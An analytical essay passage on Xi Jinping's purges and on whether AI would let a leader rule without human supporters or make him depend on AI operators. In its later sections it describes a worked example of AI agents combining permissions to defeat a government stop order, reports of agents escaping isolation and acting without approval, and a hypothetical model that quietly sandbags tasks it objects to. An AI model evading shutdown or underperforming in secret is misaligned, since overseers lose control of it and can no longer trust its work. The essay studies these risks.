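The separate columns are hard to compare, because alternates fill vacancies among the full members and more than a dozen had moved up before the Fifth Plenum. The last row totals 97 fewer people than the first, but Xi did not purge all of them. The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the Party, 24 of them full members and the rest presumably alternates. Of the other 64, some had died, the Party had expelled others earlier, and the rest may have been ill, under investigation or abroad.

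The same caution applies to the Fourth Plenum, where OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, counted 61 absentees. One had died, the Party had expelled ten, and the fate of the other 50 was unknown. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, reports that the number of alternates had already fallen from 171 to 167 before the meeting, so 61 is slightly too high. In 2026 the Party probably expelled some of those whose absence in 2025 was unexplained.

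Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told Loo that the Party had expelled about a fifth of the full members since 2022, which is unprecedented in the reform era. He added that those expelled had won their seats after ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign, so they had already survived years of scrutiny.

The purges have hit the army hardest. OSW counted 33 generals on the Central Committee, and 22 of them (two-thirds) missed the Fourth Plenum, compared with about 11 percent of everyone else on the committee. The most important officers to fall include five of the six generals who joined the Central Military Commission in 2022.

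| Officer | Post | Expelled from the Party |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Military commission member, defence minister | June 2024 |
| He Weidong | Military commission vice-chairman, Politburo member | October 2025 |
| Miao Hua | Military commission member, head of political work | October 2025 |
| He Hongjun | Deputy head of political work | October 2025 |
| Wang Xiubin | Deputy head of the joint operations command centre | October 2025 |
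| Lin Xiangyang | Commander of the Eastern Theatre, opposite Taiwan | October 2025 |
| Qin Shutong | Political commissar of the ground forces | October 2025 |
| Yuan Huazhi | Political commissar of the navy | October 2025 |
| Wang Houbin | Commander of the Rocket Force | October 2025 |
| Wang Chunning | Commander of the People's Armed Police | October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Military commission vice-chairman, Politburo member | September 2026 |
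| Liu Zhenli | Military commission member, chief of the joint staff | September 2026 |

The nine names from October 2025 appear in The Young Reporter's *Live* (2025), a Hong Kong student newspaper's running account of the Fourth Plenum. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline, law* (2026) gives the Politburo's decision on the last two. The table is incomplete. The Fifth Plenum's 33 expulsions included 16 officers, and six generals lost their seats in the national legislature in June 2026 (Phoebe Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026). Losing a seat often signals trouble but is not an expulsion from the Party.

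The 17 civilians included Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member who had run Xinjiang, as well as a former industry minister and a former chief securities regulator. Then, on 24 November, the Party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, in a brief Xinhua notice, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). Of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022, he is the fourth to fall, though the Party has not yet expelled him.

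### Strength or fear

All this could mean that Xi no longer needs a coalition. The essay in the Journal of Democracy argues that his two predecessors mostly left top figures alone to keep a balance between factions, while Xi purges people to show his power and has "no allies, only servants". Chen Gang sees the plenum's approval of so many expulsions as an endorsement by the Party as a whole.

That approval is weak evidence, because the accused were not there to vote and it would have been dangerous for anyone else to object. A committee that was terrified of Xi would have voted the same way as one that admired him. The vote does count against reciprocal accountability, at least for now. In Shirk's account, officials could bargain because leaders competed for their support. In November 2025, Guoguang Wu, a specialist on Party politics, saw no serious challenger to Xi, though he thought Xi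 had trouble managing the elite (Wu 2025). Without a challenger, electors have little to bargain with because they have nobody else to vote for.

The vacancies on the military commission are better evidence for the view that Xi needs nobody. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China's 2027 "Campaign" Season* (2026), by Damien Ma, finds no sign of urgency about filling the five empty seats. If Xi's survival depended on the support of seven commissioners, leaving those seats empty would be an extraordinary risk.

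But the empty seats also fit the opposite reading, in which Xi fears his coalition and must keep rebuilding it, since nobody can use a vacant command against him. The seats may also be a poor guide to who his essential supporters are. The people who could remove him quickly are more likely to be the commanders nearest Beijing, his bodyguards and whoever controls access to him. Cai Qi, whom Carnegie describes as Xi's de facto chief of staff, runs the same General Office from which Wang Dongxing organised the arrests of 1976. As far as outsiders can tell, Xi has left Cai in place.

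Fear would also explain why generals have fallen so much more often than civilians. The leadership accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of disloyalty as well as corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). The survivor, General Zhang Shengmin, is the sort of ally Shih's theory predicts. M. Taylor Fravel notes in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* that Zhang Shengmin's career has been in discipline and personnel, not in operations or training. An unsigned blog, Thoughts on China, adds that he comes from the Rocket Force and has investigated and largely destroyed its leadership, which was his most natural source of followers. The blog is a weak source on a general's personal ties, but its reasoning is sensible.

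Many of the cases have a less dramatic explanation. A China Leadership Monitor study of officers' biographies found more support for the view that most military purges are meant to clean up corruption-prone parts of the army so that it can fight. On this account, Xi has a principal-agent problem. He can remove any subordinate but can't get the bureaucracy to behave, and the purges have probably made the army less ready by leaving posts empty or in inexperienced hands. The explanation also fits the case of a securities regulator, who handles a great deal of money and commands no troops. But it is hard to test, because if corruption is common, investigators can find some in almost anyone's file, with or without digital tools. A true charge therefore doesn't show why they investigated that person.

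Xi's purges are hard to explain simply because they have reached people he promoted or trusted. Chen Jining rose quickly under him before coming under investigation, as CNA's *From rising star to investigation* (2026) recounts, and Zhang Youxia was a close ally. In the model of Melnick and colleagues, a leader gradually removes the people he doesn't trust, so those who last become safer. Xi has led the Party since 2012, yet his purges have grown. This is partly because he has had less time to judge new appointees, but that doesn't explain the purge of Zhang.

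A likelier explanation is that the job makes its holder more dangerous. An officer who is harmless as a deputy may become a threat after several years as vice-chairman, when many senior officers owe him their promotions, even if his feelings about Xi have not changed. A leader who worries about this has to keep replacing people however well he knows them. Better surveillance would only partly help, because even if he knew exactly how loyal a general was today, he would not know what the general would do with more power in five years.

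The evidence fits a leader who needs some coalition but no particular member of it. In selectorate theory, this is a small winning coalition (W) drawn from a large selectorate (S), and purges are easy because many people would take the vacant places. But purges can also make the remaining members insecure. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, wrote that for weeks the big rumour had been about the Party secretary of Chongqing, and that he had no idea what Chen Jining had done. If officials are equally unable to guess who is next, their places are as insecure as in Zeilberger's extreme case, and under the theory Xi should have to reward them more generously. Fear may make those extra rewards unnecessary, because people who mistrust one another find it hard to plot. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, expected the case against Zhang Youxia to spread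 mistrust across the whole system.

### What to look for at the 2027 congress

Xi will almost certainly take a fourth term, but that will not help distinguish between these explanations, because all of them allow for it. The choice of the other leaders will be more useful evidence. Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi’s Fourth Term*, expected the main question to be whether Xi names an heir.

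If Xi needs no coalition, he could safely name a successor and promote able people with large followings, since they would be no danger to him. There would be no political reason for purges to cluster around the Party congress, and he might leave the Central Military Commission nearly empty for years.

If he fears his coalition, he is likely to avoid naming an heir, because officials would gather around that person as they did around Lin Biao. He is also likely to pass over well-connected officials in favor of people like the scribblers, and to choose new members of the military commission who come from different services and have few ties to each other. Researchers could test part of this within days of the congress by using Shih's measure of connections to compare the new Standing Committee with the one chosen in 2022.

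If the main aim is to clean up the army, the vacant seats should go to experienced commanders with good records, whatever their connections.

The clues so far are ambiguous. Alternates are usually promoted in an order that reflects the votes each received at the congress. According to Hu, the Fifth Plenum passed over five alternates who ranked above the ten it promoted. The Fourth Plenum had also ignored the order, and passed over every army officer on the list. So Xi, or those acting for him, can set aside one of the few visible results of a Party election. Carnegie reports that 40 percent of the recently promoted alternates were born in the 1970s. Young newcomers tend to have small followings, which would suit a leader who wanted weak allies. But officials born in the 1950s and 1960s are reaching retirement, so any leader would need younger people.

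More purges before the congress would not settle the matter either. Ma argues in the Carnegie article that discipline has become a way of vetting candidates, and that a clean record now counts along with loyalty to Xi. Opinion Global's *Xi’s Forever Purge* also expects more purges before the congress, as part of a lasting effort to build a Party that could govern well under any leader. But Xi would purge officials just as actively in those months if he feared a plot.

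The two years after the congress should give better evidence of why Xi purges officials. By then he will have chosen or kept every senior figure, after the Party's most thorough vetting ever. If he has the officials he wants, expulsions should fall. If he starts removing people he has just promoted, as he did after 2022, it will be hard to believe that he was only looking for honest officials.

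## The case that AI lets the leader rule with fewer people

Xi has replaced many of the people around him, but their replacements may come to worry him too. Some writers on AI think a ruler could eventually replace such people with machines. The strongest version of their argument is that AI could take over both the work of government and the use of force, and that people who do neither have no means of removing a ruler.

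### Machines that need no persuading

The political scientist Steven Feldstein made an early version of this argument in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), when AI in policing mostly meant recognising faces and searching messages. He began with the police and soldiers a ruler needs to repress his opponents. They are expensive and can turn on him, a danger that grows as he relies on them more.

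AI would ease the problem because the most advanced surveillance needs fairly few people. Human agents have limited time and attention, while software can go through everyone's messages. People who expect a program to report them are careful about what they say, so the police need to beat and arrest fewer of them. Another paper, Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (2019), lists three advantages of AI for autocrats, the first being that it "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems". A policeman may hesitate to inform on his neighbours, a risk that software avoids. A *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted by CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, also points out that no one has to pay software to read text messages.

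Feldstein's main Chinese example, Xinjiang, supports only part of this. Authorities there combined camera footage, phone data, and bank and health records in a program that flagged suspects, whom security forces then detained. But they also built police stations every few hundred feet in some districts and staffed them with tens of thousands of agents. The region's security budget reportedly rose from $27 million in 2015 to over $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017. Feldstein thought the same surveillance would have cost far more without AI, which is plausible, but Xinjiang used AI to watch far more people and still needed a large number of police to do it.

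He later put more weight on the people who use the technology. In USIP's *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021), he argued that digital tools can transform repression in states such as China and Russia, which already have capable security agencies. Countries such as Bangladesh and Uganda lack the disciplined forces and trained analysts to use these tools well. His argument implies that a ruler needs capable security agencies before AI can help him much.

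Feldstein also thought rulers now had more to fear from the public than from insiders. Coups accounted for 48.6 percent of autocrats' exits between 1946 and 1988, but 13 percent between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and lost elections were the most common causes. These figures cover autocracies in general, and a Chinese leader faces no national election he could lose. Student protests preceded the removal of both Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, so controlling the public might have helped them, but the Party elders could still have dismissed them.

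### Singular loyalty

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a much bolder claim in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers to provide force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate, which limits what a ruler can do.

AI could remove this limit if it had "singular loyalty", meaning that it obeyed one person above any law, office or institution. A ruler has to earn and keep a general's allegiance, but he could have engineers build it into an AI system. He would also need ideology less. Davidson told the podcast AXRP (episode 46) that leaders who seize power today need justifications their supporters can rally behind, because those supporters have their own ethical standards. He also mentioned a military regime in Ghana that handed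 power back because so much of society would not cooperate. With sufficiently powerful AI, such a regime might replace the people who refused.

Most of the report concerns people who want to seize power, which Xi already has. The most important part for China is the prediction that a ruler who came to power with human help could later replace all of his helpers, including his closest allies, and act entirely as he liked.

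The authors assume AI that is better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They describe this as much more advanced than the AI of April 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the argument still depends on machines that can do physical work as well as office work.

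The case also depends on AI doing what the ruler wants. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, but this helps a ruler only if the operators share his goals.

Forethought describes a danger that applies to democracies and autocracies alike, but it wrote its remedies for democracies. It wants AI systems to follow the law, armies to buy from several suppliers, legislatures to oversee the most advanced projects, and no one person to control enough military AI to stage a coup. In China, the bodies that would enforce such rules answer to the Party, and its leader could probably drop any rule that got in his way. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority elsewhere may also drop such rules.

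A Chinese leader would also find it easier to get AI systems that are loyal to him. In Forethought's scenarios, a president has to overcome courts, journalists and officials who resign in protest. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi already has overall responsibility for its work, so it would seem normal for military software to obey the chairman.

But software that obeys the chairman will obey whoever holds that office. The Central Committee decides who sits on the commission, so it could transfer control of the software by replacing the chairman. Xi would be free of the committee only if the software obeyed him personally, whatever the committee decided. An order to build that would be much harder to pass off as routine, because every other senior figure would see that their votes no longer counted.

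### From a small coalition to none

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies selectorate theory to AI. Citing *The Logic of Political Survival*, it says that dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon or overthrow them. The paper argues that a dictator would no longer depend on these supporters if AI that followed his commands performed the key functions of the state. He could build a police force and army of drones and robots to suppress any uprising.

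Most of the people who administer a state are not in the winning coalition, but this passage treats the two groups as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is much stronger for the army and police, because commanders belong to the coalition and their power comes from the people who obey them.

The simplified model from earlier shows why a ruler would want to replace every supporter. Even with a coalition of one, he would have to spend about 10 percent of his revenue. If no human's defection could remove him from power, a challenger would have nobody's support to buy, and the ruler would need to spend nothing. A ruler who automated nearly everything but still depended on one commander would therefore gain very little.

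MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI supporters could stay loyal permanently, because a regime could save a copy of a loyal system and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Unlike purges, this would keep the AI systems from gaining followers or remembering past favours, as long-serving generals do.

### Four steps in China

Valentin Weber expects China to move in this direction. His *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) describes the present system as corrupt, costly and dependent on a lot of human effort. He thinks the Party wants one that needs "little human participation", with AI working through drones, driverless vehicles and humanoid robots. Weber writes mainly about policing and Forethought mainly about coups, but together their arguments suggest four steps by which a Chinese leader could depend less on other people.

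| Step | People he would need less | AI required |
|---|---|---|
| Watch officials | Inspectors, and officials who report on their own work | Present systems, where the data are good |
| Cut their discretion | Officials who decide how to carry out orders | Present systems, for routine decisions |
| Do their work | Clerks, then managers and Party secretaries | Present systems for much of the paperwork, far stronger ones for running a county |
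| Replace their force | Police and soldiers | Far stronger systems, with capable robots |

The leader would start with surveillance because he can't safely replace officials until he has another way of knowing what is going on. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, by Weber's count, and has begun to combine data across provincial borders. One project covers Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, and another covers Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Together these areas have 283 million people, about a fifth of China's population. Weber argues that local officials will lose the ability to play down riots and exaggerate successes, because camera footage, unlike their reports, isn't shaped by hopes of promotion. Reports from Tibet, however, still pass through layers of bureaucrats.

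Cameras can't reveal a false output figure the way they can reveal a riot, and officials themselves produce many of the records that might. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, similarly argues that bureaucrats and Party loyalists have reasons to manipulate the measures used in systems that predict political threats. Watching is the step AI comes closest to handling today, but the leader would still need someone to check the data.

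Next he would limit what officials can decide for themselves. An official in a county office that allocates cheap housing can now favour a cousin or quietly ignore an instruction from Beijing. Both would be much harder if software ranked the applicants and recorded every exception. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the first two cities. One AI agent coordinates others that handle matters such as traffic and commerce, while people set the goals and approve crucial decisions.

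Officials' discretion also protects people from a ruler. As Forethought notes, government employees can refuse an order they consider illegitimate or tell the public about it. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they are short of staff. A Chinese leader could use cheap AI labour to examine every official's finances, then prosecute only the ones he distrusted. He could do much of this without replacing any cadres, although he would still need investigators to make the arrests.

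Doing the officials' work is harder. Hangzhou already has chatbots that answer administrative questions, but a county Party secretary has to settle disputes, deal with floods and persuade people to do things they don't want to. Replacing him would require something close to the expert administrator that Forethought assumes. But the gain for the leader would be large. County secretaries now have some protection as a group because the Party could not quickly replace them all. Once one AI system could run a county, the leader could copy it 2,772 times, and the secretaries would lose that protection.

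Replacing the people who use force for the leader matters most, and it is also the furthest off. A police bureau in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025, but Weber reported that Chinese police robots could only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, not arrest anyone. He expects this to change. Until it does, even a ruler who can see everything has to send people to act on what he sees. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, in the Journal of Democracy, that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey.

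Davidson thinks a ruler would not have to automate the whole army. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters succeed by convincing each unit that the others have already joined them, which is why they seize radio stations. Davidson argues that a tenth of the forces could be enough to seize power if they were certain to obey one person and the rest did nothing. Such a force would also help a ruler already in office, because plotters would struggle to convince anyone that he had lost all support if everyone knew that a tenth of his forces could not change sides.

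Even some of the argument's proponents don't think recent AI could free a ruler from depending on other people. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level for good. She worried about later systems that could do most or all human work.

### Rivals who still hold office

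The four steps replace people who do things for the leader, but they don't by themselves remove the people who could oust him. A Politburo member whose ministry runs on software still has his seat and his vote, and a general still commands his troops until robots can replace them. Allies who expect AI to replace them therefore have both a reason to move against the leader beforehand and the means to do it.

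The simplified model shows how strong that reason could be. In the earlier example, the leader's 200 supporters turn down a challenger's offer of 5 million yuan each because they expect to keep their places for a long time. Suppose instead that everyone knows machines will replace the supporters at the end of this year, whoever is in power. The supporters then have no future years in their places to lose by defecting, so the leader has to match the 5 million, which takes all his revenue. Even that would not be enough if the challenger could convincingly promise to scrap the machines, because a defector would also have a one-in-ten chance of a lasting place under the new leader.

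Proponents can reply that such a date may never come. Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In the example she gave Qureshi, Americans still vote, but AI systems controlled by technology companies help choose the candidates, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. The old checks on power still exist but have little effect.

In a Chinese version, the Central Committee would still meet every year and elect the Politburo. Provincial secretaries would keep their titles, but Beijing would control the software that ran their provinces. Generals would keep their ranks but command fewer and fewer soldiers. Each change could have an ordinary justification, such as reducing corruption or keeping up with the American army. By the time the leader's rivals agreed that they were in danger, they might have few means left to resist.

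Hadshar gives several reasons why people might fail to stop this even though almost all of them would lose by it. AI could develop faster than institutions can respond. People might not notice what was happening, or war or unemployment might distract them. Some of the existing elite might become so rich from AI that they stopped objecting.

These reasons are less convincing for senior Chinese Communist Party officials than for American voters. The officials have spent their careers watching for small changes in who has power, so they are unlikely to miss this one. They would also be hard to buy off. A general who accepts money to let machines replace his soldiers has to trust the leader to keep paying him once he is no longer needed. He has good reason not to, since Forethought itself predicts that rulers could discard their closest allies.

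A better answer for China is that the leader's rivals may already be too weak or frightened to act. Outsiders have seen no organised resistance to the purges. If Xi can remove so many senior figures with ordinary investigators, he might also stay in power while machines replace his remaining allies. But fear and careful appointments would protect him during those years, and AI would help mainly afterwards, by making his position permanent.

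Gradual automation might also stop short of one-person rule. In her post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar discusses an argument that it is difficult to end up with one person in charge unless somebody seizes power. If that is right, gradual automation could leave China with a handful of people controlling the machines and a leader who still had to worry about each of them.

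## The case that the leader would depend on those who run the AI

The few people in control of the AI would include its operators as well as politicians. Every AI system needs people and organisations to build it, supply its parts, and run, update and repair it. On the opposing view, a leader who replaces cadres with AI only exchanges dependence on one group for dependence on another. He might even be worse off, because a competent county secretary is easier to find than someone who can repair the software that runs every county.

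### From an order to an arrest

Suppose the leader wants to know which provincial officials have been meeting an expelled general's friends, and wants those officials detained by morning. Today he would ask the discipline commission. With AI, he would type the request into a terminal, and it would seem to go straight to the machine.

In fact many people are involved. Telecom firms supply the phone records, city police the camera footage, and hotels the bookings. Technicians at a computing centre keep the servers running and decide which jobs go first. The developer's engineers chose the training examples for the model that flags suspicious meetings, so they had some say in whether dinner with an old classmate counts as suspicious. An administrator decides who may search which records, and whose records are off limits to everyone. Other engineers install updates, and repair staff can get into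 nearly everything when something breaks. Investigators then still have to visit forty addresses.

| Stage | Who controls it | What they could do without openly refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Telecom firms, police camera units, hotels | Leave out one person's phone |
| Computing centre | Technicians and their managers | Put the job at the back of the queue |
| Model development | AI companies | Train the model to overlook certain meetings |
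| Access rights | System administrators | Hide a name, or copy the list to a rival |
| Updates | Software engineers | Change the model after the leader's staff have tested it |
| Repair | Contractors | Work slowly, or keep a secret way back in |
| Enforcement | Investigators and police | Arrive late, or warn the suspect |

If the technicians who run the AI left one name off a list of 40, the leader couldn't tell from the list that it was incomplete. He would again have a principal-agent problem, with technicians in place of cadres. He may also be worse at judging technicians, since a leader like Xi has run a county but never trained a model.

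### Why twenty operators could matter more than twenty secretaries

County secretaries work in parallel, so if one refuses an order, the other 2,771 counties can still carry it out. But the stages in the table run in sequence, so a failure at any of them can stop the process everywhere.

Suppose one system runs all 2,772 counties and only 20 engineers know how to keep it working. If they walk out, replacements need half a year to learn the job, and the leader loses 26 weeks of work in every county, or about 72,000 county-weeks. If 20 county secretaries refuse instead and the Party replaces each within a week, he loses 20 county-weeks, about 3,600 times less. This is an extreme case, since real counties would go back to paper and a careful leader would keep some of the old staff for that purpose, though he would then still be paying people the machines had replaced.

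The engineers would also find it easier to act together, because twenty people in one building can reach an agreement faster than county secretaries spread across the country. And if few others have their skills, they can demand much more than ordinary supporters, as shown in the earlier calculation of what a leader must give scarce supporters.

Most of this leverage is over work and would not by itself remove the leader. But the few people who run the army's communications, the surveillance of senior officials or the systems that protect his residence could cut off his information for a day while someone else moved against him. In selectorate theory, these operators would have joined the winning coalition, whatever their job titles.

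The people who run the AI have no troops, so a leader could use soldiers to threaten them. Threats work well when he can see whether people have obeyed, so he could probably force a technician to turn a server back on. They work less well for subtler tasks, because a soldier can't tell whether an engineer has repaired the model or taught it to overlook someone. The leader would need a second engineer to check the first. If he relies on soldiers to control his engineers, he also still depends on the army's loyalty.

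### Legal powers without control

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes how an authority could keep every legal power over its computers and still lose control of them. Capture occurs when a power the authority has declared indispensable, such as the power to stop a program, fails and no independent path remains to restore it. A path is independent only if those running the system cannot alter, block, impersonate or revoke any part of it.

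Their example begins just after a government has ordered a dangerous AI program to stop. Five software agents manage the computers, each with a narrow job: military planning, scheduling work, cyber defence, checking identities, and keeping important services running. No agent is allowed to overrule the government, and none can do so alone from that starting point, but together they can.

AI agents can get around a government order to stop a program through steps that are each within some agent's permissions. In one sequence, the scheduler classifies the program as critical and makes a standby copy. The continuity agent can start this copy because the order covered only copies that existed when the government issued it. In another, the planning agent marks the program as critical and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order as suspicious. The flag cancels the order and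 the continuity agent restarts the program, while the official record still shows the order in force.

Ten of the 31 possible groupings of the five agents can defeat the order. Four different offices had each approved one emergency power. None of these powers is dangerous alone, but two of the six possible pairs are, so looking at the permissions separately would not reveal the danger.

Independent monitoring and a separate login would let officials see that the program is running and stop it again, but the continuity agent could keep restarting it. To prevent this, officials would have to remove the agent's authority to restart the program or record the stop where no agent can change it. Recording the stop this way can also block legitimate restarts when the system cannot confirm that they are allowed.

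Sahoo and Shenk worked this example out by hand, without software or an experiment, and they make no claim about political outcomes. They chose the agents' rules themselves, though one important part is realistic, because common server-management software restarts halted programs if its settings still call for them. The example shows only that such a failure is possible in one design, and doesn't establish that it is likely in Beijing.

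The mechanism would work the same way if the general secretary gave the order and people had arranged the permissions on purpose. Sahoo and Shenk note that a faction or a supplier could keep full control of a system after its lawful authority had lost it. A Chinese leader could then approve every plan he was shown, while the system offered only plans that its operators found acceptable. The operators would have no reason to depose him, since they would gain more from his approval than from his removal.

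The leader could still send soldiers to cut the power without relying on the people who run the AI. That would stop the system but not make it work for him, and the more tasks he automates, the worse this option becomes. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that their methods could also strengthen an incumbent's grip, since a leader could use them to find and close the gaps before anyone exploited them.

### The emperor and the guard commander

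The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a related argument in *Nexus* (2024). Autocrats have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from popular revolutions, and Harari thinks AI could become the most dangerous subordinate. To take over an autocracy, it might need to influence only one suspicious leader, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past courts, legislatures and newspapers. If a program predicts that the leader's defence minister will kill him in the morning, he depends on a judgment he can't check. He could destroy an ally by believing it or risk his life by ignoring it.

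Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, in control of the information Tiberius received from Rome. Sejanus had much of the power while Tiberius remained emperor.

Sejanus is better evidence about an AI's operators than about the AI itself, because he was a man with ambitions and a large armed force. An AI system might have no wish to rule, but the person who adjusts it could use it as Sejanus used the emperor's letters. According to ancient historians, a second source of information saved Tiberius. His sister-in-law got a warning to him by another route, and he had Sejanus executed. But he needed a new guard commander to do it, and Tacitus reports that this man later had Tiberius smothered.

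Harari's argument therefore depends on the leader having no other source of information. Xi has a discipline commission, two security ministries and a personal staff, all of which could contradict a program. He would become as vulnerable as Tiberius only if he dismissed them, whether to save money or because he trusted the program more, or if they all relied on the same program.

### Who holds these positions in China

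The state has considerable power over the people who build and run AI. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, belongs to the Party's chain of command as much as the government's. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, wrote in June 2026 about making the digital economy safer as it grows, according to Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026). The state newspaper Guangming Daily reported in September that developers have to register large models, and that national standards set minimum requirements for training data and for the models that government offices use. Regulators are also moving from one-off checks to risk assessments throughout a model's life, which makes sense because an update can change a model after it passes its first inspection.

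A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 3 puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership, as Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary on the news site Huanqiu. According to the law scholar Zou Xuegeng, a network operator that neglects its duties and causes especially serious harm can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the staff directly responsible up to 1 million. A large company could easily pay its fine, while the fine for staff would ruin many engineers, but neither would deter people who thought they were about to choose the next general secretary. The threat of prison, which the police and investigators can make, might deter them.

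The telecom networks belong mainly to three state companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. The Party can replace their chiefs much as it replaces a provincial secretary. It has less direct control over private developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It can refuse to register their models, but it did not choose most of their engineers, and its disciplinary system exists mainly for Party members and public employees. The police can arrest anyone, but arresting engineers leaves fewer people able to repair the systems.

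The security ministries are probably the operators a leader should watch most closely, because they have both information and officers who can detain people. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025), writing in the China Leadership Monitor, found that the Ministry of State Security had become more prominent under Xi and apparently gained political influence.

None of these organisations controls every stage from the phone record to the arrest. A telecom firm has the records but no police, and a developer with a model still needs someone else's data. This division gives the leader some protection, because his operators would have to cooperate to use the system against him. It also makes the system slower and less complete, and every project that joins databases to improve it gives more power to the people who manage the connection.

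### Chen Yixin's warning

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out his view of AI's dangers on 13 September 2026 in an article in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine. Caixin reproduced it under its original title, roughly "build a full security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development", and Cowhig (2026) translated it into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen begins with Xi's instructions, among them that China must keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI. He treats security as a baseline requirement for AI and innovation as the force that drives it.

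Chen then lists six risks, the first of which is to political security. Over 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and their daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. He argues that hostile forces can now produce fake videos, rumours and automated accounts cheaply and in bulk. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him calling this a "direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

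The second risk is hacking. Chen cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attacks are becoming automatic. The third is espionage and leaks, partly because Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also mentions popular open-source agents, known in China as "lobsters", which outsiders could use to take control of a user's device. The fourth is that countries with a lead in AI restrict China's access to technology. The fifth is the risk to society from algorithms nobody can inspect, poisoned training data, and automated decisions that are hard to hold anyone responsible for. The sixth is war, which he expects to favour whichever side has the better algorithms.

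Chen attributes the political threat to foreigners and malicious users. Sacha Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, reads the article as evidence that the Party worries mainly about keeping control of the political process, and the order of Chen's list supports that reading. But the problems that would give operators power over a leader come fifth on the list, under social governance. Anyone who can poison the training data of a welfare program could do the same to a program that monitors generals.

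As minister of state security, Chen could hardly write in a public magazine that the general secretary might come to depend too much on engineers or on the Ministry of State Security, so his silence doesn't show that he sees no such danger. The article is good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to worry about, but not of what it worries about in private.

His remedies include closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, new laws, more research on chips and software, and a platform for monitoring AI risks. Home-grown chips would reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers, who are also part of the chain from order to result. But the monitoring platform would add a link to that chain, because its staff would know where every important system was weak.

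In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for AI to be a "trusted tool" and to always remain under human control, Xinhua reported. He was speaking about humanity in general, but a leader who worries about his operators has to ask which humans would have that control.

### Whether the machine itself obeys

All the arguments so far, for and against, assume that AI does what the people running it want, which is not always true. Sahoo and Shenk cite a recent incident in which AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through shared infrastructure, pooled their findings and extended their activity from one run to the next. They also mention reports of AI taking unapproved actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. They add that nobody has yet seen agents capture the infrastructure they run on.

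A ruler might have more trouble with a model that quietly underperformed than with those agents, which did more than they should have. For example, its training might have left it with something like ethical objections to certain work, and it might do that work badly instead of refusing.

An AI model that carried out only part of an order without reporting it would behave much like the local officials Anthony Saich described, who feign compliance. Asked for a list of people to arrest, it might return a short one, and the leader could not tell whether the model had left names out, an engineer had removed them, or few people belonged on the list.

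He would also have trouble testing whether the model did worse on tasks it objected to. If it completed 90 percent of ordinary tasks but only 80 percent of those, an inspector would need roughly 200 comparable tasks of each kind, and someone able to mark them, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. That is feasible for processing permits but not for coups, because there are too few comparable cases to test.

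This example is invented, and a Chinese developer could try to train such objections out of the AI. But to give the leader an AI loyal only to him, the developer would have to succeed and then prove it to him, even though he cannot read the code.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) goes further and argues that authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies to AI that escapes the control of law and government. Law works on people and companies, which can fear punishment, and Veitch thinks autonomous software lies outside it altogether. He compares the problem to polluted air, which even a strict government can't stop at its border. The comparison seems too strong for present systems, which still run on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. His point about punishment is harder to dismiss, because Xi controls officials largely through the threat of punishment, which doesn't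 work on a program.
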